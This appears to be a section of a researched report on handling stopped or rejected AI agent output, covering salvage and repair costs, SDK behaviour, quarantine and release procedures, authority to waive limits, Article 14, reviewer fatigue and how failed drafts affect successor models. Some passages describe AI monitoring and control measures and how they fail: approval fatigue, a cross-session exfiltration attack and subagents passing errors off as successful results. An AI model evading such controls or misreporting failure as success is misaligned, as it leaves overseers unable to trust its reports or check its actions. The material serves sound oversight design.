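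Whether rejected work is usable as it stands depends heavily on how it failed. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source software maintainers to review AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed automatic tests. These patches covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of them. In *CURA*, by contrast, about one in ten runs that hit the step limit had done the task correctly. If a usable output needs no repair, the analyst's threshold is 5/60, or about 8%. Runs that exceeded a budget would meet that threshold, but patches that failed a good set of tests would not. Both samples are small and they come from different kinds of work, but they differ in the expected direction.

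The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, after METR adjusted for the fact that they also rejected 32% of human patches that projects had actually accepted. They also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable. Comparing METR's averages suggests that about a third of the patches they rejected were more than 80% of the way there, assuming that every patch they accepted was too. A rule that deletes rejected work would delete those patches as well.

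### How long repair takes

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large software projects. METR staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none that the projects could accept unchanged. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one, compared with an average of 78 minutes for the original developers to do the tasks from scratch. The estimate was 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the eleven that failed.

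On those figures, even a patch with faulty core functions was worth about half an hour, if inspecting it took less time than that. METR describes the estimates as very rough. Its staff, not the projects' developers, made them by comparing each patch with the human solution. The model also dates from early 2025. Much of the repair work was adding missing tests and documentation, which a stopped agent would also tend to leave undone.

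Lijo reanalysed METR's earlier experiment with experienced developers, which timed fixes to work that reviewers sent back but didn't isolate failed AI output. On the 230 tasks with recorded times, developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, though the difference was not statistically significant. The developers had already corrected the work before submitting it, so these figures leave out most of the effort of making an agent's output presentable.

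Repair can be very cheap when a check identifies the fault. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents repaired pull requests that broke coding rules. Given a checker's findings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made repairs that compiled in 90% of runs, at an average cost of $0.17 per change including the checker. This favours keeping some outputs that fail a policy check, since much of the inspection is already done when the refusal identifies the rule and the line. But the rule may also limit who can see the output. If it bars the analyst from having the customer's data, returning the report to her breaks the rule again, even if she could quickly cut the paragraph.

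Without a specific diagnosis, repair by AI may be no better than starting over. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) took 536 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together on the web, and compared a plain rerun with two methods in which an AI first criticised the failed attempt. At equal budgets, the criticism gave no advantage. In the terms of the rule, R was about as large as D, so there was nothing to gain from inspection. The RestartSmart experiment tested the broader question of whether failed work helps another AI that takes over.

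Failed repairs also add to the cost. In *SecondChance*, runs in which the agent had a plan took a median of 7 to 12 agent calls on tasks with a known fix. When failed attempts were included, one complete recovery took 21 calls with GPT-6.1 Sol and 415 with the much older Llama 3.3 70B. A delegator who sends failed work to a weak model to save money could easily spend more than the task was worth.

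A returned output is therefore more useful with the reason for its failure attached, but people often don't record one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to speed up slow code in public projects. Of 480 rejected attempts, 37% were closed within a day without a comment from any person. Anyone who wanted to salvage one of those fixes would have to work out what was wrong with it.

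### What agent software returns

Software for building agents varies in how much of a stopped task it returns. The table covers budget and infrastructure failures and the general states of one protocol.

| Software | What stopped the work | What the delegator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | Spending or turn limit | The reason, the cost and a session ID, but no final result |
| Claude Code, helper agent | Rate limit or server error after some text | The partial work |
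| Claude Code, helper agent | Rate limit before any text | A report of failure |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turn limit | An error with data from the run attached, or a final output that the developer's own code supplies |
| A2A protocol | Task failed, canceled or rejected | The status, plus any artifacts the agent attached |

The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's agent-building library, fills in the final result field only when a run succeeds, so a program that reads only that field gets nothing from a run that hit its spending limit. But the library also delivers the agent's text in separate messages during the run, and a developer who saved them would still have the seven sections. The session ID also lets the delegator resume the task with everything the agent had read, worked out and done, or fork the session to try another approach without altering the original.

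This is a cautious compromise. No program can treat a missing result as a finished report, and a simple one-question program also gets an error, which stops it from continuing. But an analyst who has only a session ID can't read the draft unless a developer has saved the messages or built a way for her to reopen the session.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now returns more partial work than it used to. It can delegate parts of a task to helper agents, called subagents, and until July 2026 it could mishandle their failures in two opposite ways. If a rate limit or server error cut off a subagent, it could fail silently, and its partial work never reached the main agent. A subagent could also pass on an error message, such as a usage-limit notice, as if it were a successful result. Anthropic's release notes list fixes for both problems in version 2.1.199, which Classmethod's *Claude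 Code v2.1.199 Major Updates* (2026) described on 3 July. That version also keeps a reply interrupted by a server error and marks it as incomplete, whereas earlier versions discarded the whole reply.

These fixes address part of the argument for discarding partial work. The main agent is now told that the work is incomplete, so it can keep the work without mistaking it for a finished result. Anthropic also fixed a case in which a subagent that stopped before writing anything returned an empty result. The main agent could mistake this for a finding that there was nothing to report, so the subagent now reports a failure.

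Two later changes let work continue after it stops. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a feature that automatically resumes an interrupted turn once a usage limit resets. A November release lets users reopen a finished subagent and send it another message, even after a restart.

OpenAI's Agents SDK gives the developer more control. When an agent exceeds its turn limit, the library raises an error and attaches data from the run, which the developer can use to recover the agent's work. The developer can also write a handler that supplies a final output instead of the error. A handler could return the seven sections under the heading "Incomplete: stopped at the limit", which would suit the analyst. Returning them without the heading would recreate the fault in ConnectOnion's pipeline, because the next program would receive them as an ordinary final output.

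A2A, short for Agent2Agent, is a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different companies can assign tasks to each other. A task can end as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. "Rejected" means that the agent declined the task, not that the delegator refused its work. The task record stores its status and its artifacts (outputs) in separate fields, so a failed task can come back with partial work attached. But the artifacts field is optional, so another company's agent could return only the status "failed". A delegator who wants partial work from an outside agent should agree on that before assigning the task.

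Anthropic handles policy failures differently from interruptions. If its safeguards stop a subagent, the main agent receives no instruction to finish the job from the subagent's partial work. Since 6 November 2026, Claude Code has told the main agent to retry with a narrower request or inform the user, and not to do the work itself (Anthropic, 2026). This difference is reasonable because the subagent's text may have triggered the safeguard, whereas a rate limit gives the main agent no reason to distrust the text it receives.

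## Holding rejected output for inspection and controlled release

Returning a report that contains a customer's personal data may repeat the breach, but deleting it would also destroy the six sections that contain none. Quarantine is a compromise in which the system keeps everything the task produced but blocks its use until an authorized person records a decision. Factories treat faulty parts this way, and message systems do much the same with messages they cannot process.

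### Faulty parts and undeliverable messages

ISO 9001 is an international standard for managing quality. Its clause 8.7 covers nonconforming outputs, which are products or services that miss a requirement. According to ISO 9001 Checklist's *8.7 Control of Nonconforming Outputs*, a company must deal with such an output in one or more of these ways:

- correct it
- segregate it, contain it, return it or suspend supply
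- inform the customer
- obtain authorisation to accept it under a concession

If a factory makes a batch of bolts 2 millimetres too long, a machinist can shorten them. An inspector then measures them again, because a corrected output needs a fresh check, as ISMS.online explains. If the bolts are 2 millimetres too short, nobody can correct them, but the factory may still sell them if a customer agrees to take them, perhaps for a bracket that carries little weight. This agreement is called a concession, and the European Union Agency for Railways' *Concession* gives the official definition as permission to use or release something that does not meet its requirements. A concession generally covers a limited quantity or period and a specific use, so accepting one batch of short bolts does not change the design.

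The factory must also keep records. *Interpretation of ISO 9001:2015 cl.8.7 Control of nonconforming outputs* (2016) quotes the 2015 edition of the standard, which requires them to include the fault, the action taken, any concession, and the authority that decided. The interpretation argues that even a fault corrected on the spot needs a record, since a company cannot analyse problems it never wrote down. A new edition of the standard appeared in September 2026, but ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* describes its changes as mainly editorial, and DNV says certificates under the old edition stay valid until 30 September 2029.

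Software engineers hold failed messages in a similar way. An online shop might put each order in a queue for its billing program. If an order has a malformed address that crashes the program, the queue may deliver that order repeatedly. To stop this, the message system moves the order to a dead-letter queue after a set number of failed attempts, and the order stays there until an engineer deals with it. RabbitMQ, a widely used message system, labels each message it moves with the reason, the time and the original queue. The engineer can fix the address and send the order back to the billing program, or delete it.

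Neither practice fits AI output perfectly. A dead-letter queue keeps a bad message away from other programs, but usually any engineer with access can send it back, whether or not she has the authority to accept the fault. ISO 9001 deals with authority, but reading a rejected report can do harm in a way that looking at a rejected bolt does not. The reader may be a person who has no right to the customer's data, or another language model whose own work the report may influence.

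### A procedure for a failed AI task

For the market report, a full procedure would run as follows:

1. Freeze the output. The software stops the agent, cancels any messages waiting to go out, and saves read-only copies of the draft, the gathered material and the trajectory. It also computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Label it with the constraint it failed and by how much. Here the label would read "Limit $5.00, spent $5.60, 12% over. Sections 8 to 10 missing. Privacy check not run." The system writes the label from its own records, not from the agent's account.
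3. Restrict access. The mailing system and all other agents lose access. Since nobody has checked the report for personal data, only people cleared to see customers' records may open it.
4. Inspect it in isolation. The software runs the privacy check that it skipped, which flags section 4. A privacy officer opens the report in a viewer that cannot follow links, run code or send anything. She uses the trajectory to find out whether any other section drew on the same customer's record, and none did.
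5. Repair the fault and re-run the failed check. The privacy officer cuts the paragraph from section 4, and the new version passes.
6. Choose a disposition for each part of the report.
7. Log who decided what, and why.
8. Delete on a schedule. The company might delete the original section 4 and the trajectory after a week and the clean draft after a month, subject to the laws on keeping records and erasing personal data.

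The analyst and the privacy officer end up with several decisions about one report:

| Part | What it failed | Disposition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections 1–3 and 5–7 | Spending limit | Release, with the overrun waived for this report only | Analyst |
| Section 4 | Spending limit and privacy rule | Repair, then release once the redacted version passes | Privacy officer on the data, analyst on the cost |
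| Search results and database rows | Privacy rule, for the customer's record | Destroy the record, keep the rest | Privacy officer |
| Sections 8–10 | Never written | New task with its own limit | Analyst |

Someone can correct a policy failure by removing the customer's data so that the report complies with the rule. The privacy check must then be run again. A budget failure can't be corrected, because the agent has already spent $5.60 and no edit will bring that below $5. Rerunning the budget check would therefore be pointless, and the six sections, like the short bolts, can be released only under a concession.

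The privacy check should run again only after the text has changed, because many such checks use a language model and their verdicts can vary between runs. If a check misses a real breach 10% of the time and each run is independent, someone who submits the same faulty section three times has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one pass. The log should show every attempt, so that a reviewer can tell whether a section passed because it was repaired or by chance.

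The log needs protection from tampering by the agent or by anyone who regrets a decision. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a design for limiting what agents can do on someone's behalf, includes in each entry a hash of the entry before it, so changing or removing an old entry breaks the chain. Cutting off the newest entries would leave no visible break, so Muruaga recommends regularly publishing the latest hash elsewhere. Anthropic has taken a simpler step with Claude Code, whose July release notes (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205*) list a rule that blocks tampering with the files that record a session. The log should also identify the customer's data by its location in the file, since a log that quoted the data would also have to be quarantined.

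Rerouting does not always need a person. Tomašev and colleagues list overspending and a failed check on an intermediate result among the reasons to reassign a task. They would let software reassign it automatically if the failure is reversible, but stop the task or call in a person if the failure is irreversible and the stakes are high. Software could therefore send the three missing sections to another agent, since writing them has no effect on the outside world, but it could not reassign a failed bank transfer this way. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a task can be passed repeatedly between agents that are barely able to do it, and suggest waiting periods or rising fees for repeated reassignment. For the market report, a limit of one automatic reassignment would be enough.

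### Who may override what

The analyst can waive the $5 limit because she set it, but she cannot waive the rule on customers' data, which belongs to the company, protects the customer, and may partly be law. In general, only the party that set a constraint, or someone that party has authorized, can grant an exception.

| Constraint | Who can waive it |
|---|---|
| $5 limit on the report | The analyst |
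| Her department's monthly AI budget | The budget holder |
| Company rule on customers' data | Whoever the company has authorised, if it allows exceptions |
| The model provider's safeguards | The provider |
| Data protection law | Nobody in the company, beyond the exceptions in the law itself |

Manufacturers already follow this principle. A company's quality manual, *8.7 Control of Nonconforming Outputs*, permits using a faulty part, as it is or after a repair, only with prior approval. Under the aerospace industry's version of ISO 9001, that approval must come from the organisation responsible for the design or someone it has authorised, so the person on the factory floor who needs the part doesn't decide whether it is strong enough.

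Software can enforce some of these boundaries. In October, Anthropic (2026) added shared monthly budgets for groups of Claude Code users, which apply on top of each member's own limit. An analyst who raised her own limit would still be bound by the group's. Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. An organisation can add "hard deny" rules to it that hold even when a user asks for an exception (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). However, a user can get around these rules by leaving auto mode or running the command herself. A rule meant to bind the analyst must be enforced where she cannot switch it off, such as on the server that sends the company's mail.

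The question gets harder when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the analyst's agent is a coordinator that hands the writing to a second agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent pass on only the access that the subtask requires, never everything it has. Muruaga extends the idea to budgets. The system fixes the ceilings when a session opens, no agent can negotiate them, and each step down the chain can lower a ceiling but not raise it. Each agent also inherits what the agents above it have already spent:

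ceiling(writer) ≤ ceiling(coordinator)

spent(writer) ≥ spent(coordinator)

The writer can therefore never have more left to spend than the coordinator had. If the coordinator has a $5 ceiling and has spent $1.50, the writer starts with at most $3.50. When the writer runs out, neither agent can grant more. The analyst can, but only by opening a new session, because ceilings never rise within a session.

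Muruaga proves the same result for the damage an agent can do. Each resource, such as a customer database, is scored by how much harm its misuse could cause, and an agent can reach only resources whose score is within its remaining harm ceiling. An attacker who takes over the writer can't reach any resource that the coordinator couldn't. The proof assumes the company scores its resources consistently.

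These ceilings limit what agents may do next, but they don't determine whether anyone may accept work already done. The $5.60 is already spent, so a shrinking ceiling is no reason to refuse the draft. But permission to release work is limited in the same way. A coordinator that never had the power to waive the privacy rule cannot accept the writer's section 4 on the analyst's behalf and must pass the decision up.

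Whoever releases the output also takes responsibility for it. In the scheme Tomašev and colleagues describe, the coordinator must check the writer's work and answer for it to the analyst, and cannot blame the writer for faults. For long chains, they add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. The release of a rejected output is a natural place for a firebreak. Since an agent cannot pay damages or lose its job, asking the human is usually the only meaningful option, unless a company takes responsibility for the agent.

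An approval can be as narrow as an ISO concession. In Muruaga's design, a high-impact action needs a single-use approval tied by a hash to the exact action, target and content. If the analyst approves sending six sections to the sales director and someone then adds the original section 4, the hash no longer matches and the system blocks the report. It also blocks any action that it cannot log first.

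Allowing approvals preserved some useful work in Muruaga's tests, which used 949 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack agents. When the system refused every action that needed approval, the controls lowered the share of users' tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points. With approvals available, the drop was 8.6 points. This is some evidence for controlled release over outright refusal, but Muruaga simulated the human approver, so the result leaves out the time real people would need and the mistakes they would make.

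Muruaga's system can forbid combinations of actions, such as reading confidential records and then emailing an outsider, but it tracks them only within one session. In Muruaga's tests, an attack that read the data in one session and sent it in another succeeded. Quarantine can split the same actions across sessions without any attack, as when an agent writes a report on Monday and a different program sends it on Wednesday. The label therefore has to stay with the report after its release, so that it still shows the mailing program that the agent had read a customer's record.

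### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems for screening job applicants but not an ordinary tool for writing market reports. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers decide not to use it in a particular situation, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

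The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

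Whether Article 14 covers releasing an output that a check has blocked depends on what the person is overriding. If an AI system rejects a job applicant and a recruiter invites her to an interview anyway, the recruiter has overridden the system's output, which the article plainly covers. But if the system ranks 50 applicants, a separate fairness check blocks the ranking, and the recruiter wants to use it anyway, she would be overriding the check to follow the system's output, which is nearly the opposite of what the article describes.

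The stated aim of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which supports the narrower reading. Rejecting an AI's decision serves that aim, but pushing through a blocked decision usually works against it. The case is harder when the check that blocked the decision is itself part of the high-risk system. Its refusal is then arguably one of the system's outputs, and a reviewer who finds that the check made a mistake could claim the power to reverse it. Even on that reading, Article 14 only obliges the provider to make the reversal possible. It does not entitle the recruiter to ignore her employer's rules or discrimination law.

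One paragraph of the article comes close to requiring quarantine, in which output can be inspected but not used until it is released. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, its user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule covers every match, even those that passed every check. It does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

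### What quarantine costs

Quarantining rejected output saves work only if someone reviews it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, treats checking as work that needs planned capacity. It recommends that teams record how long reviews take and how often reviewers accept something they should have refused. The capacity needed depends mostly on how often tasks fail. At the benchmark failure rates described earlier, 2.4% and 19.3%, a company that runs 200 agent tasks a day would have about 5 or 39 rejected outputs daily. At 5 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 24 minutes or a little over 3 hours. Experts in GDPval needed 109 minutes to review professional work. At that pace, the higher failure rate would require about 70 hours of review a day, or nine full-time reviewers.

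A review queue keeps growing if outputs arrive faster than reviewers can clear them. If 39 outputs arrive each day and the reviewers clear 30, the backlog after 20 working days is 180 outputs, and a new arrival waits about six days. The analyst may have needed her report that afternoon. If the company also deletes everything after two weeks, it will soon be deleting outputs that nobody has opened. It is then in effect discarding its failed work, but it pays for storage and keeps customers' data longer than if it had deleted the work at once.

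The most effective remedy is to send fewer outputs to quarantine. A report that failed only its budget check, and has since passed every other check, can go straight to the analyst with its label attached. She owns the limit it broke, so making her wait for someone else's permission protects nobody. The mailing system should still have no access to the report until she decides. Once someone has accounted for the agent's side effects, the system can also delete outputs that aren't worth opening under the previous section's inspection rule. The outputs left in quarantine are then mostly policy failures, for which another person's judgement is worth the delay.

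Each item left in the queue also needs an owner and a deadline. Otherwise, people outside the queue can't tell whether it is unread or empty. A sensible default at the deadline is to delete an output that broke a policy, and to remind the delegator about one that only went over budget. Releasing items automatically at the deadline would let anyone get past a privacy rule by waiting.

Reviewers can also empty the queue too quickly by approving whatever is in it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, so the high rate is weak evidence of careless review. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.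 Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers had less to lose than they would have had on their own projects. In the experiment, testers saw a long run of routine requests with nothing to distinguish the dangerous one, whereas every item in quarantine has already failed a check and is labeled with the reason. But if a privacy filter is wrong nine times out of ten, reviewers will soon give its labels no more attention than they would a routine request. Tomašev and colleagues call this alarm fatigue, and recommend saving the demanding reviews for uncertain or critical cases.

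People seem to take more care over larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Plans may give people more to disagree with, or rejecting one may be a normal way to ask for changes. Still, the difference is some reason to show the privacy officer the flagged paragraph and ask her for one decision on the whole market report, rather than seven separate approvals.

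She also needs to see what she is approving. Since 30 October, Claude Code has refused to let a user approve a blocked action that she cannot read in full, even if her window is simply too small. An approval from someone who had no real chance to check the output adds no protection and mainly provides a person to blame. Tomašev and colleagues call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A company can test whether reviewers are checking the output with a version of Anthropic's experiment, by occasionally adding a report with an invented customer's details to the queue and counting how often reviewers release it.

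## Does failed work help or mislead the next AI that takes over?

Even if reviewers clear the first seven sections of the market report, sections 8 to 10 are still missing. If the analyst gives the task to a second agent, she has to decide how much of the first agent's work to pass on.

| What she passes on | What the second agent receives |
|---|---|
| The whole trajectory | Every search, tool result, draft and piece of reasoning, in order |
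| A summary | A short account of what the first agent tried and where it stopped |
| The work product | The seven sections as files |
| Nothing (a cold restart) | The original assignment |

Passing on more of the first agent's work leaves the second agent less to repeat, but also gives it more of the first agent's mistakes. A language model produces each word from its context, which is all the text it has received or written so far. A wrong draft in the context can therefore affect the answer even after the model has judged the draft wrong.

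### Wrong drafts lead to more wrong answers

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured this effect in 11 models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles. They collected attempts from three models and kept the problems that those models solved only some of the time. Each of the 11 models then attempted these problems both from scratch and with a wrong draft in its context and an instruction to check the draft first. Most of the models received drafts written by a different model, so the experiment resembles rerouting a task to another model.

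Performance typically fell by 10–20%, but the spread was wide. These are the results for six of the models on problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.75% | 98.75% | 95.00% |
| GPT-5 | 88.75% | 88.13% | 86.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.00% | 95.00% | 92.50% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.25% | 43.75% | 43.75% |
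| Qwen3-32B | 65.00% | 41.25% | 30.00% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.88% | 17.50% | 21.25% |

Only ten AIME problems met the selection rule, and each model attempted each one 16 times. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 gave 141 correct answers instead of 142, while GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can run, fell from 83 to 28. GPT-5 did worse on the following year's competition, where one wrong draft lowered its score by almost six points. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and the Gemini models only on competition mathematics, because of the expense, so their results don't show how well those models resist wrong drafts in code or science.

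Even when the prompt said the draft was incorrect and warned against copying its answer, the models still did worse than with no draft on every set of problems except general knowledge. Results from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, suggest that the models were reusing parts of a method they had been told was wrong. Any answer to the game can be drawn as a tree of operations, and Cheng and colleagues counted how many changes it takes to turn one tree into another. Answers that models wrote with a wrong draft in context were closer to the draft's tree than answers they wrote without a draft.

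When Nemotron models correctly judged the draft to be wrong, they recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its normal accuracy even when it had judged the draft correctly. These results overstate how well the models handle bad drafts, because they leave out every run in which the model misjudged the draft.

Every draft in the experiment was wrong by design, which limits how far the results apply to stopped work. A draft that stopped because the money ran out may be correct up to that point, and Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally improved results. If a correct draft adds as much accuracy as a wrong one removes, passing the draft on helps whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

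### What makes a model more resistant

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning protects a model from earlier errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. But models that reasoned at length before answering were not affected.

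Cheng and colleagues found large losses in models that also reason at length. The tasks may explain the difference. A model that reasons at length can easily recompute a running total, because the dictionary and all the words are still in its context. But a wrong solution to a competition problem offers a plausible method, and finding the flaw may be about as hard as solving the problem.

A warning may also help. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer into a conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as a user's suggestion, and never corrected it. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by a further 14% or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also in Cheng's experiment, where one wrong draft did not lower its score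 by more than five points on any of the four mathematics sets. The prompt in that experiment included an instruction to check the draft, whereas Nam and colleagues gave no such instruction and capped the model's thinking at 2,048 tokens. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different problems, but it suggests that it helps to tell the next agent the earlier work may be wrong and to give it enough thinking tokens to check.

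For small models, it is often safest to pass on none of the failed work. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave 378 short programming tasks to models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When a program failed, the model got up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions. The table shows the share of tasks the model had solved by the end.

| Model size | Original task only | Plus failed program and a notice that it was wrong | Plus failed program and test results | The same, plus an instruction to explain the failure first |
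|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they simply tried again, and the differences at 7 billion parameters were too small to be reliable. Showing a model its test results had no measurable benefit over just telling it that it had failed. Models with their failed program in context produced a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. Verma also points out that repair so often looks effective because it is compared with no retry at all. By that comparison, showing the smallest model its test results appears to add 12 points, but the extra attempts alone account for more than that gain.

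The loss shrank as the models' first attempts improved, with a correlation of 0.96 across six combinations of model and numerical precision. Verma's explanation is that copying a better model's failed program does less harm. *Repair or Resample?*, however, found that criticising a failed attempt gave no advantage, even in larger systems of several agents.

Leaving a failed request in the transcript can make a model more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied models of up to 1.7 billion parameters just after a tool had rejected one of their requests. When the transcript included the failed request and its error message, the probability that a model would choose the same request again from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the wording of the request accounted for 83%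 of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the request did not help. Replacing the request with a short description of the failure, which ordinary software can generate, removed 76% of the effect.

Deleting the failed request and restarting from the earlier transcript produced the most repetition, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats, because a model that always picks its most likely next word will produce the same request from the same text. A cold restart therefore needs some change, such as random sampling, a different instruction or another model. Verma's retries used random sampling for this reason.

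None of these experiments gave wrong work to a model from late 2026. The strongest models in Cheng's test lost the least, so current models may lose little when someone warns them about the draft. But Sonnet 4.6, the newest large model in these five studies, was among those that did badly when nobody pointed out the error.

### Offering the edits without the reasoning

The best evidence that failed work can help comes from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Their system stops a coding agent that seems likely to fail and starts a fresh run of the same model, which can use or ignore the stopped run's edits. They tried this partly because AgentLens found that many failed runs stay close to a workable route. They tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems with tests that check whether a fix works.

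The first part, FailFast, is a small model that monitors the agent. It reads the problem and the agent's last eight steps, estimates the chance of failure, and raises an alarm when enough of its estimates are high. It can't raise an alarm in the first 20 of the 100 permitted steps, when there is little to judge.

After an alarm, the second part, RestartSmart, works as follows:

1. It lets the old run continue until the next edit is finished, which it takes to be when five steps have passed without another change.
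2. It collects the changes the run made to existing files and discards the conversation.
3. It starts a new run with the original code, the original problem and a fresh budget of steps.
4. It gives the new run a command that can display the old changes, apply them or remove them again. At first they are not applied.
5. It adds a note saying that the earlier attempt was stopped as unlikely to finish, and that its edits may be correct, incomplete or wrong. The note tells the agent to reproduce the reported fault before trying them.

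Any such monitor will stop some runs that would have succeeded. Its false-positive budget is the share of successful runs it may stop by mistake. With a budget of 5%, FailFast caught 30.5% of the failing runs of Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, and saved a fifth of all tokens if the stopped runs were not restarted. With a budget of 25%, it caught 68.3% of failing runs, so many more could be restarted, but it also interrupted far more runs that would have succeeded.

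At the 25% setting, the model solved 71.8% of problems when the new run could use the old edits, compared with 66.8% after a cold restart and 66.6% with no intervention. Wang and colleagues report percentages, from which one can work out what happened to the 194 runs that the monitor stopped out of 500:

| | Cold restart | Restart with edits available |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would have succeeded, but failed after the restart | 22 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
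| Runs that would have failed, but succeeded after the restart | 23 of 114 | 33 of 114 |
| Net change in problems solved | +1 | +26 |
| Extra tokens compared with no intervention | 18.2% | 43.8% |

Keeping the edits led to 25 more solved problems than a cold restart. Ten of these came from runs that were going to fail, and 15 came from runs that the monitor should not have stopped. Most of the benefit therefore came from preserving good work that was stopped by mistake. This is particularly relevant to budget failures, because a spending limit stops an agent whether or not its work is going well.

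Two other models showed similar but weaker results. With a 10% budget, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 48.2% to 52.2% with the edits and to 50.8% without them. Gemma4-31B rose from 62.2% to 65.2% with the edits and to 64.0% without them. The advantage over a cold restart was too small to be statistically reliable for either model alone, but it was reliable across all three together.

At the 25% setting, 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs failed after the restart when RestartSmart took the edits at the moment of the alarm, compared with 8.8% when it waited for the old run to finish its edit. A half-finished change can be worse than either the original code or the completed change. A delegator who stops an agent at a spending limit could keep a small reserve so the agent can finish its current edit.

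The wait is also one reason the method with edits used more tokens than the cold restart, since some of them went to further work by the first run. Some of the method's advantage may come from those extra tokens. A fairer comparison would have given the cold restart the same total token budget, perhaps for a second retry. For Qwen3.6-27B, a 10% budget is a compromise with a smaller increase in tokens. It raised the share of problems solved to 69.8% while using 30.3% more tokens.

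Wang and colleagues also considered passing on a written summary but rejected the idea because they had noticed that long summaries tied the new run to the old run's faulty reasoning. They report no measurements of this.

### When a restart is worth it

A monitor is useful for deciding when to restart an agent only if it can distinguish bad attempts from good ones at the same task. Many monitors mostly detect difficult tasks instead. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two problems that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A monitor that ignores the agent's work and gives every attempt its task's failure rate as a risk score gets 0.90 on the usual measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a failed attempt has a higher risk score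 than a successful one. Within either task, the same monitor gets 0.5, no better than a coin toss, so it can't help anyone decide which attempt to stop.

In the simulations with fixed token budgets, early stopping helped only when a monitor scored about 0.84–0.93 within a task. Monitors that judged early in a run scored 0.50–0.55.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Continue or Restart?*, using 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents. If a monitor stops an agent after 20,000 tokens of a 75,000-token budget, the replacement has only 55,000 left and has to explore the code again. They compared restarting in this way with letting the first attempt continue, using other recorded attempts at the same task as the replacements. Continuing solved more problems for fewer tokens in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, budget and stopping rule. With one agent and a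 75,000-token cap, for example, continuing solved 46.2% of problems, compared with 41.5% when the monitor restarted the attempts it rated below average.

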